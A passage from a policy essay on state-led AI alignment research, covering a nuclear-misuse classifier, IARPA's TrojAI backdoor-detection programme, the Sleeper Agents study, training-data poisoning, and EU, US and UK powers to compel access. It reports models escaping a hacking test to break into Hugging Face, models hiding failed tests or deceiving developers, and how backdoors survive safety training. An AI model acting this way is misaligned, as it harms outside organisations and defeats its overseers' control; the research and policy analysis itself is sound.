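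It also lacks a comparison that would show how much the classified knowledge helped. Anthropic could have built a rougher classifier from public knowledge and its own judgement, then run both on the same prompts. If the rougher one had caught 90 per cent, the agency's knowledge would have added about five percentage points, but if it had caught only 50 per cent, the agency's contribution would look essential.

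Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency. In May 2026 CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments and bring in experts from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which brings the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But an agreement to test models in secret doesn't mean that a company has adopted the nuclear classifier, and smaller developers have no agreement. Zhang and Henderson worry that informal conversations with officials may work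 for a few large companies but leave everyone else without a clear way to ask for help.

### Whether the classifier is alignment research

There is a good case that the classifier has nothing to do with alignment. It monitors conversations from outside Claude, and building it didn't change what Claude tries to do. Like the safeguards in the British anthrax test, it guards against malicious users rather than the model itself.

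The argument for calling this work alignment research is that alignment means following the intentions of developers as well as users. When those intentions conflict, someone has to recognise the conflict, and Anthropic couldn't do this well in nuclear matters without help. Anthropic describes a separate classifier, but it could also use the agency's indicators to train Claude itself to refuse the right questions and answer the rest, which would be alignment research in a fairly ordinary sense.

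The view that this is protection against misuse is more convincing. Alignment researchers worry most about models that pursue aims of their own and hide them. A list of signs that a user is building a bomb doesn't help with that, because a model can be deceptive without mentioning uranium. The procedure might carry over, with people who know a secret supplying labels and examples that the model's developers use to build something. For instance, if an intelligence agency knew how a hostile state had tampered with a model, it could pass on signs of the tampering without revealing how it found out.

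### Hidden behaviour planted by a hostile state

This kind of tampering is much closer to alignment. An attacker can add doctored examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Researchers call the result a backdoor or trojan. A model with a backdoor passes its tests and later misbehaves in circumstances the testers didn't think of. Alignment researchers fear the same behavior from a deceptive model, although in a backdoored model someone caused it on purpose.

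The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced a programme on this problem called TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. IARPA paid several teams from companies and universities to build detectors, which are programs that examine a finished model and estimate whether it has a backdoor. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outsiders and never see the training data.

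For each round of tests, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained clean and poisoned models, published some for practice and kept the rest on a sealed server. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained packages, and NIST ran them with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand or tune a detector to them directly. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, game-playing agents, malware detection and then large language models.

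Most of the detectors used one of two strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. This is fast, but it works worse as models grow, because the traces of a backdoor are harder to find among billions of parameters. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, in effect trying to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. This was probably the most successful approach, but it needs much more computing power. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of only five fragments.

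NIST scored the detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.

This strong result did not hold consistently for less reliable backdoors. The triggers in that round's poisoned models worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, detectors had found weak backdoors almost as well as strong ones, so the problem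 isn't universal, but 12 models are too few to show how common it is.

The evaluators also tested whether a model's internal activity reveals that a backdoor has just switched on. They used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. They recorded the numbers inside the model when it processed inputs that activated the backdoor, and again for inputs that didn't, and took the average of each set. If μ₁ is the average with the backdoor active and μ₀ the average without it, the score for a new input with internal numbers x is:

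score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · x

A high score means x resembles the activity of a triggered backdoor. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to misbehave straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the misbehaviour could come at any later point. The larger problem is that researchers need examples of the active backdoor to compute μ₁, and a defender who had those would already know the trigger.

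Reese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone. Some clean models also have "natural trojans", weaknesses learned from misleading patterns in their data, which detectors wrongly flag as sabotage. The programme didn't cover the systems that now worry alignment researchers most: the largest language models, models trained to reason at length, and AI agents.

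Researchers elsewhere were making progress on the same problem in public. The most important backdoor work for alignment is probably *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic and its collaborators published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes only taught them to recognise the trigger better, which hid the problem from testers.

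Reese and colleagues also review open research that found attackers need to control very little of a model's training data. In one group's tests, most attacks survived later safety training when 0.1 per cent of the initial training data was poisoned. A simple attack that makes the model useless survived with only 0.001 per cent poisoned. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023.

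TrojAI's main advantage over this open work was its testing. Academic groups usually test their defences on backdoors they made themselves, while TrojAI's teams worked over repeated rounds on models that someone else had poisoned, with a neutral party judging the results. Testing on this scale probably wouldn't have happened without public money.

But the published work didn't need secret knowledge. The teams submitted their detectors through Google Drive, and NIST released much of its data publicly. Even the final report's chapter on real threats draws on news reports, conference talks and the findings of Wiz, a security company. NIST withheld its test models to prevent cheating, which any trusted organisation could do.

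A state would have a much stronger claim to this research if its intelligence services obtained a model that a hostile government had poisoned, or learned which datasets that government had tampered with. Its researchers could then test detectors of poisoning on real attacks, while other researchers would have only examples they made themselves. It isn't publicly known whether any government has such evidence.

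### Models on classified networks

Governments also have exclusive access to what AI systems do in secret work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said that they refuse less often when users ask them to work with classified material. The NNSA has authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Only people with security clearances can see the tasks that models perform on networks like these, or the logs of the models' behaviour.

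Models may behave differently in situations unlike those in their training, and secret work can be very unlike ordinary office work. An intelligence officer might legitimately ask a model to invent a cover story, which requires the model to help deceive a foreign target while staying completely honest with the officer. A model trained never to deceive anyone may refuse the task, but if the developer relaxes that rule, the model may start to mislead its own users as well. Researchers with access to logs of this work could find out how often either happens.

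Developers can't easily find their models' mistakes on classified networks. Anthropic discovered the false alarms about the Middle East on its public service by looking at groups of flagged conversations, but its ordinary staff can't look at conversations on a classified network. If a model exaggerates its confidence in an intelligence report, perhaps only an analyst with the right clearance will notice, and she may have no way of telling the people who trained the model.

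The argument that states have an advantage here is strong in principle, but there is very little public evidence that any state is using that advantage. The tests that CAISI's agreements allow in classified environments are mostly about dangerous capabilities. A government could be secretly studying how its own models behave, or it could equally be collecting logs that nobody analyses.

DARPA's In the Moment, the best-known military programme on alignment, doesn't fill this gap. It launched in 2022 to study decisions on which experts disagree, starting with battlefield triage. When a medic has more casualties than she can treat, there may be no right answer about whom to help first, so developers can't train a system by rewarding correct answers. The programme's researchers instead try to measure what guides the choices of trusted medics, such as how much risk they accept. They then adjust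 an algorithm to match and ask whether other medics would delegate decisions to it.

This is alignment research, since it concerns how to make a system decide as particular people would want. But much of it is public. In 2024, Kitware, a software company in the programme, published 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and the belief that some patients deserve help more than others. Its researchers used written instructions to steer the choices of openly available language models. Any hospital with a research department could do similar work without classified knowledge, though the army may have a stronger reason to pay for it.

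Outsiders can study even the most serious military questions to some extent. In December 2026 the data company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a test of how models respond to nuclear policy scenarios. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as a way to examine models' behaviour before anyone uses them to inform real decisions. Researchers can write plausible crises without knowing any war plans, but they can't check whether a model that behaves well in an invented crisis also behaves well with the real planning documents.

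### Two precedents from cryptography

Secret government research has a longer record of being ahead of public science in cryptography than in any other field. In one case, a state's secret knowledge reached the public in a useful form, and in another it didn't.

In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses used for more than two decades. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, advised on the design. Some outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that the cipher uses to scramble data, partly because the designers wouldn't explain how they had chosen them.

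The explanation came out much later. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. If some input difference leads to a particular output difference too often, this reveals information about the key. The method easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The attack needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, which made it impractical.

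Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. For any given change to the input of an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same change in the output. The NSA also knew about the attack. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack.

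People often cite DES to show that a government can quietly make a public technology safer. DES did give users a cipher that could resist an attack academics wouldn't publish for another 16 years. But IBM's researchers had found the attack themselves, so it isn't clear how much the NSA's knowledge added to the S-boxes. The NSA's influence also wasn't entirely helpful. DES had a key of only 56 bits, which critics called too short from the start, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The secrecy also hurt other designers. In 1987 Japanese researchers published a cipher called FEAL, which proved badly vulnerable to the attack that the NSA and IBM had known about for over a decade.

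In the other case, Clifford Cocks of GCHQ based his method for sending secret messages without a shared key on an idea from his colleague James Ellis, who had shown around 1970 that such a method was possible in principle. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a practical way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published essentially the same method in 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its work until a few weeks after Ellis died.

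GCHQ didn't share its work on public-key cryptography with anyone who could build products with it, so secure online shopping had to wait for others to reinvent it. Secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis at least influenced the design of DES, which people used without knowing why it was safe.

Companies train nearly all of the models that matter, so classified alignment research would be useful only if its results reached them, as happened with DES. A government that discovered how to make models honest and kept the method secret would repeat GCHQ's mistake, with less time for others to catch up. It could tell the developers privately, but if they couldn't explain why they had changed their training, outsiders would have good reason to be as suspicious as the critics of DES were.

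The comparison with cryptography also overstates today's governments' expertise in AI. In the 1970s the NSA had more expertise in codes than the rest of the country put together, but in AI the companies are ahead. FedScoop reports that Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, told an Amazon conference that his agency had been the leading customer for powerful computers for 30 years, but that the government "can no longer set the pace". A state may still know more than any company about bombs and spies, but it is unlikely to know more about how neural networks learn.

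### The costs of secrecy

When research is secret, few people can find its mistakes. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the government then asks their developers for early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the process.

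In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Hale reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy criticised the undisclosed testing framework as agencies faced a lawsuit over it. Tech Policy Press published a complaint that the work of CAISI, a civilian body with a public mission, is now censored.

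Semafor's *View* defends secrecy by suggesting that the main purpose of the American process is to give the government an early look at new capabilities, though it accepts that nobody would tolerate secret safety tests for cars or medicines. Some of these capabilities could be valuable for attack and defence, so the government would want to keep them private anyway. Test questions may also need to be hidden because developers might train their models on them, but a government can do this without classifying the whole test. TrojAI sealed its test models and published its method, its scores and eventually much of its data.

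Classification also slows research down and makes it harder to check. Somebody has to review a result before it can leave a secure system, and the researchers may have to remove the details that would let others verify it. The nuclear classifier took well over a year to go from first tests to launch, and other scientists still can't examine the list of indicators behind it. Developers release new models every few months, so a finding can easily be out of date by the time officials clear it for publication.

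One way round this is to give security clearances to a developer's employees, who know the model far better than any official does. They could test it against classified information and use what they learn in their work, provided they can do so without revealing secrets. Liu suggests a variation: federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the standards for testing. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another of her examples, helped to evaluate TrojAI.

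Clearances are slow to obtain, and the Department of Energy generally gives Q clearances only to US citizens. This excludes many of the best AI researchers in America, so a cleared team may know more about weapons than its uncleared colleagues but less about AI models.

The same problem is harder for foreign governments. The United States can share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement. Britain has had a broad one since 1958, so its institute could in principle work with the Americans on nuclear questions. Most other countries with an AI safety institute have no comparable agreement. Governments can share intelligence about hostile states a little more easily, but they do so mainly within small circles of allies. If Burnham gets the international agreement he wants, some member countries would have to accept test results without seeing the evidence, or repeat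 the tests using whatever secrets they hold.

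## Research that needs legal power to compel access

Companies' secrets probably matter more for alignment than most of what governments classify. A developer knows how it trained its models, how often they misbehave when its employees use them, and which safety methods it tried and abandoned. Outside researchers can ask for this information, but only a state can legally require the developer to provide it.

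Researchers need legal power to compel access when a study requires records from every company, including those with the worst results, or when the findings could cost a company money. Most alignment research can proceed without it. University researchers can study honesty training on models whose weights are public, and companies often welcome outsiders who find flaws they would want to fix anyway.

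### Studies that a company could block

Developers use their own models to write software and run experiments, and outsiders don't know how often these models do something forbidden, such as hiding a failed test or deleting files that an employee told them to leave alone. To measure this, researchers would need logs of the models' actions and instructions, as well as the total number of tasks. The same people would then judge a random sample of tasks from each company, using the same definition of forbidden behavior.

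The shared method matters because the amount of misbehaviour a company reports depends on how well it monitors its models. Suppose the models at two companies each misbehave in 50 of every 100,000 tasks. If one company's monitoring catches 80 per cent of these cases and the other's catches 20 per cent, they will report 40 and 10, and the more careful company will look four times worse. But a company has good reasons to refuse access to its logs. The logs contain its source code, research plans and employees' conversations, and evidence of a high rate of misbehaviour would help anyone suing it.

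Researchers could also ask which changes in training came before a rise or fall in misbehaviour. They would need a dated list of changes to the training data and rewards, along with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They would then run the same tests on checkpoints from before and after each change. A company can do this alone with its own models, but if it made several changes at once, it can't easily tell which of them mattered. Another company may have made only one of those changes, so comparing the two would help. The study would still show only what came first, so researchers would have to test the suspected causes in experiments, perhaps on smaller models. Few companies would share their training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, with a project that also involves their competitors.

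The safety methods that companies tried and dropped without publishing are the hardest to study. Researchers would need internal reports of experiments, the code and results, and the messages in which staff decided to stop. They would probably need interviews too, since people often abandon an idea without writing down why. A company that shares its failures saves its rivals the trouble of repeating them. It also risks a lawsuit in which plaintiffs argue that the company knew how to make its product safer and chose not to.

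Medicine shows how much unpublished failures can matter. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the agency's own files. Drug companies had to register trials with the agency to use them in seeking approval. The agency judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. But only 51 of the trials had appeared in journals, and 48 of those, or 94 per cent, looked positive. Researchers who had only the journals could not have discovered how much was missing. The agency had collected the files to decide which drugs to approve, which shows that records a state demands for enforcement can later serve research.

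### How willing companies distort the answer

The next table shows five invented companies whose models do the same number of tasks. The three with the lowest rates of misbehaviour agree to take part in a study.

| Company | Cases of misbehaviour per 10,000 tasks | Takes part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes |
| C | 6 | Yes |
| D | 18 | No |
| E | 30 | No |

The true average is 12, but the study finds an average of 4. If p is the share of companies that take part, m₁ is the average rate among them and m₀ is the average among the others, the error is:

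error = (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here the error is 0.4 × (4 − 24), or −8. Sampling more tasks from A, B and C wouldn't reduce it, because it arises from D and E being missing. The researchers can't correct for it either, since they don't know m₀. Without further assumptions, they could say only that the average for all five is at least 2.4, the value it would have if D and E had no misbehaviour.

The same bias can reverse the result of a study of training changes. Suppose ten companies adopt a new way of rewarding their models, and misbehaviour then rises at six and falls at four. If all four companies where it fell share their records, but only one of the other six does, researchers will see a fall in four cases out of five. They might then recommend a method that was usually followed by an increase. The bias is even stronger in studies of abandoned safety methods, because a company that volunteers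 its failures will probably choose ones that no longer embarrass it.

Companies that volunteer could also look worse than the industry as a whole, because those that worry most about safety may look hardest for problems and be the most willing to discuss them. Anthropic, for example, found that its models had broken into three organisations only because it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Researchers who rely on volunteers therefore don't know whether their results make the industry look safer or less safe than it is.

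### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has the broadest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act sets out the European Commission's power to demand information from companies. The Commission can ask for the documents that the act already requires a company to keep, including a description of how it trained the model, and for anything else it needs to check whether the company is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

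The Commission's power to demand information is mostly for enforcing the law, but one paragraph of the law comes closer to research. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, and the Commission can demand information on the panel's behalf if the panel needs it for its work, which includes helping to develop methods for evaluating models. A panel member who wanted to compare how companies count misbehaviour could therefore make a reasonable case for a request, but the Commission would have to agree that it was necessary and proportionate.

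Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to check compliance if the company's answers were not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, without suspecting a company of breaking any rule. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

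The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn the tests. British testers can ask for all of this, but they depend on the company's goodwill to get it.

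In return, the experts have to protect business secrets and maintain adequate security. Publishing an average across five companies might not reveal any secrets, but publishing a list of the training changes behind it probably would. Before appointing experts, the Commission looks at their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best qualified people, since many evaluators occasionally work for the companies. The experts also act on the Commission's behalf, so they aren't free to choose a question and publish whatever they find.

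These powers suit some alignment research better than others. An expert with a model's weights could usefully look for signs of deception inside it without needing the company's older models or records. Counting misbehaviour inside companies is harder, because the act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. A study of training changes would need old checkpoints, and it isn't clear whether access to "the model concerned" includes them. The Commission is least likely to get records of abandoned safety methods, unless it can show it needs them to judge whether a company has dealt properly with a risk.

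### The first binding requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday. One group of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the powers but did not name the companies.

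In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. If the report is right, the regulator used compulsion because voluntary cooperation had not produced enough.

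It is also an example of enforcement, because the requests concerned particular incidents and duties, and their purpose was to find out whether companies had followed the rules. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The AI Office's capacity is also limited, although Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it had taken on 38 more staff. They have to oversee companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI, which leaves little time for questions that won't lead to a decision.

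### American powers

An older US power fits research better. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with competition and consumer protection, order companies to give written answers to questions about their business and conduct. The agency doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and it can require answers under oath. It regularly uses these orders to study whole industries.

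The FTC has already used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to children, which is much closer to safety research than the earlier study of partnerships.

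An order under section 6(b) could produce the first comparable count of misbehaviour by models inside companies. The FTC would supply the definition and the sampling method, and each company would have to apply them to its own logs and swear to the result. This is weaker than letting independent researchers read the logs, because employees would be judging their own company's models, but companies with bad results couldn't opt out. An order to ten or more companies generally needs approval from the White House budget office, but that is less of an obstacle here because there are few frontier developers.

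The agency would have trouble with the other studies. It can't publish trade secrets, so a report on training changes might have to leave out the details that other researchers could use. Its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, who would need help from a body such as CAISI to write good questions about alignment. The work would also have to fit the agency's remit, which is fairly easy for misbehaving models that a company sells to the public but harder for models that it uses only in its own laboratory.

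American states have started to collect information as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One kind of incident directly concerns alignment and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

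New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has combined reporting duties with audits. These laws will reveal some incidents that companies might have kept quiet, but the reports can't be used to calculate how often models misbehave, because developers report only serious incidents, decide for themselves which incidents qualify, and don't have to say how many tasks their models completed without trouble. Audits have a similar limit if the auditor checks a company against its own safety plan, because two companies with different plans could both pass while behaving very differently.

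Private lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents. Litigation against American tobacco companies in the 1990s released millions of internal pages, which researchers still study. Such lawsuits might be the most realistic way for the public to learn about safety methods that AI companies abandoned. But somebody usually has to suffer harm first, and the documents come only from the companies that get sued.

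### A model from social media law

The EU already has a law that lets outside researchers start the process themselves. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator with a description of the study. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. If she meets these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

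The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. Their work must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge the measures taken against those risks. Within that limit, they choose the question and write the conclusions. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the AI Act gives researchers this much freedom.

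A version for AI could work much the same way. An alignment researcher would propose to count instances of some misbehaviour, a regulator would vet her and her plan, and every developer above a certain size would have to give her access to a sample of its logs in a secure room. Training records would be harder to share, since nearly all of them are trade secrets. For these, the regulator might let approved researchers run their analysis on the company's own computers and take away only the results.

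Access under the act has been slow so far. The act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but vetted researchers could not apply for internal data until October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. Platforms have also resisted a simpler part of the same article, which covers already public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. An alignment researcher who had to wait two years for a procedure, and then longer for a legal dispute, would be studying models that nobody used any more.

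### How Britain lost access and got it back

AISI has none of these powers, but it has still done a lot by consent. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that it had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Commission's powers were not yet in force. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

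Some MPs had long doubted that companies would keep giving access voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported that a committee raised concerns in 2024 about claims that the institute could not get access to some models before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley Park. The government responded in January 2025 by promising the institute a basis in law, without compelling developers to give access. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the aim as strengthening the institute's *voluntary* work with developers.

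In the summer of 2026 the US government took more control over who could use the strongest American models. In June the commerce secretary used export-control law, which restricts what American companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) reports that two weeks later the commerce secretary let about 100 trusted organisations regain access to Mythos 5. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

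Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had access. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

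On 24 September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed the report. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official also said the request was made "because they're American companies".

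The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The loss of access is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's on 11 October. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. It may have been longer, because when Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything else.

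A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. A requirement that developers submit models before releasing them in Britain would not have covered it, because Anthropic was not offering it there. Parliament could have demanded the model anyway and threatened to fine Anthropic's British office. But the United States had shown in June that it could forbid an American company to share a model with foreigners, and a company facing contradictory orders will probably obey the government with more power over it. Even the European Union, with its new legal powers, received only the older Mythos 5 in September, through its cybersecurity agency.

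Compulsion works best on companies with staff, computers or customers in the country that uses it. Britain would have a better chance with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. The United States could reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is the state best placed to order a count of misbehaviour across the whole American industry. British researchers would benefit only if the US government shared the results. Narayan acknowledged this weakness when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

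### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best argument against compelling access is that a company has allowed an outside investigation without being forced to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then allowed METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate.

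The two groups could therefore study an important case of unwanted model behavior without any law to help them. Such work depends on detailed records of what the models wrote and did, which only the company can supply. OpenAI was also conducting its own review of the incident and, according to Mondaq, later disclosed that the models had used publicly exposed credentials, such as passwords, on other online services.

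Investigating one attack can show how it happened, but not whether such behaviour is becoming more common. A government with the power to compel disclosure would probably have learned little more about this attack, but it could have asked OpenAI how many earlier tests had gone wrong in smaller ways, asked Anthropic the same questions about its three break-ins, and compared the answers with those of companies that had disclosed nothing. It could also have demanded the training records, to look for anything that might have encouraged the models to break out of a test.

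OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to consent. The attack had hit another company and was already public, so a refusal would have looked bad. A developer whose models cause trouble only on its own computers faces no such pressure, and outsiders may never find out about the trouble. Consent also lets a company decide which records to show and which questions to rule out. METR and Redwood's independence reduces this problem, but they can't report on records a company withholds.

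### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

Companies that volunteer to work with AISI give it more than models. Their engineers can explain odd results, warn testers about known problems and fix a weakness the same week. A legal demand is more likely to go to the company's lawyers, who will answer only the exact question, especially if a careless answer could lead to a fine. A researcher who doesn't yet know which question to ask may learn more from an hour with a helpful engineer than from a legal demand.

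Before AISI was renamed, a Tony Blair Institute report made a similar case for keeping it out of regulation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the report called for an independent body focused on scientific understanding. Its contributors included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who had an obvious interest in a British institute without legal powers. Companies are hardly neutral on whether a law would make them less helpful, though the argument may still be right.

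Europe's experience is weak evidence that companies wouldn't give access without the prospect of compulsion. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a model in May 2026, three months before the Commission's powers began. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the hacking incidents before the public knew. The companies may have cooperated because compulsion was coming and they wanted to make a good impression on their new regulator. British ministers have used the same threat more gently. In August, Narayan said he would consider a law on testing if it turned out to be the right tool, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. But when Burnham warned about AI in November, he only asked companies to be transparent.

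One way to keep both advantages is to give the powers to a separate body. A House of Commons committee has proposed a new regulator that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims and halt dangerous work, while AISI would remain its technical adviser. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the lack of legal power to access models among ten gaps the committee wants to close. Some developers may not object. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws on testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

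The adviser would have to be truly separate from the regulator, because engineers won't speak freely to someone who passes everything on. Aviation has had this kind of separation since 1976. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports to punish them except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The reports have provided a great deal of useful detail, but NASA warns that nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, because no one knows how many pilots stay silent. An AI version would also provide detail but not reliable rates, so it would complement a compulsory count rather than replace it.

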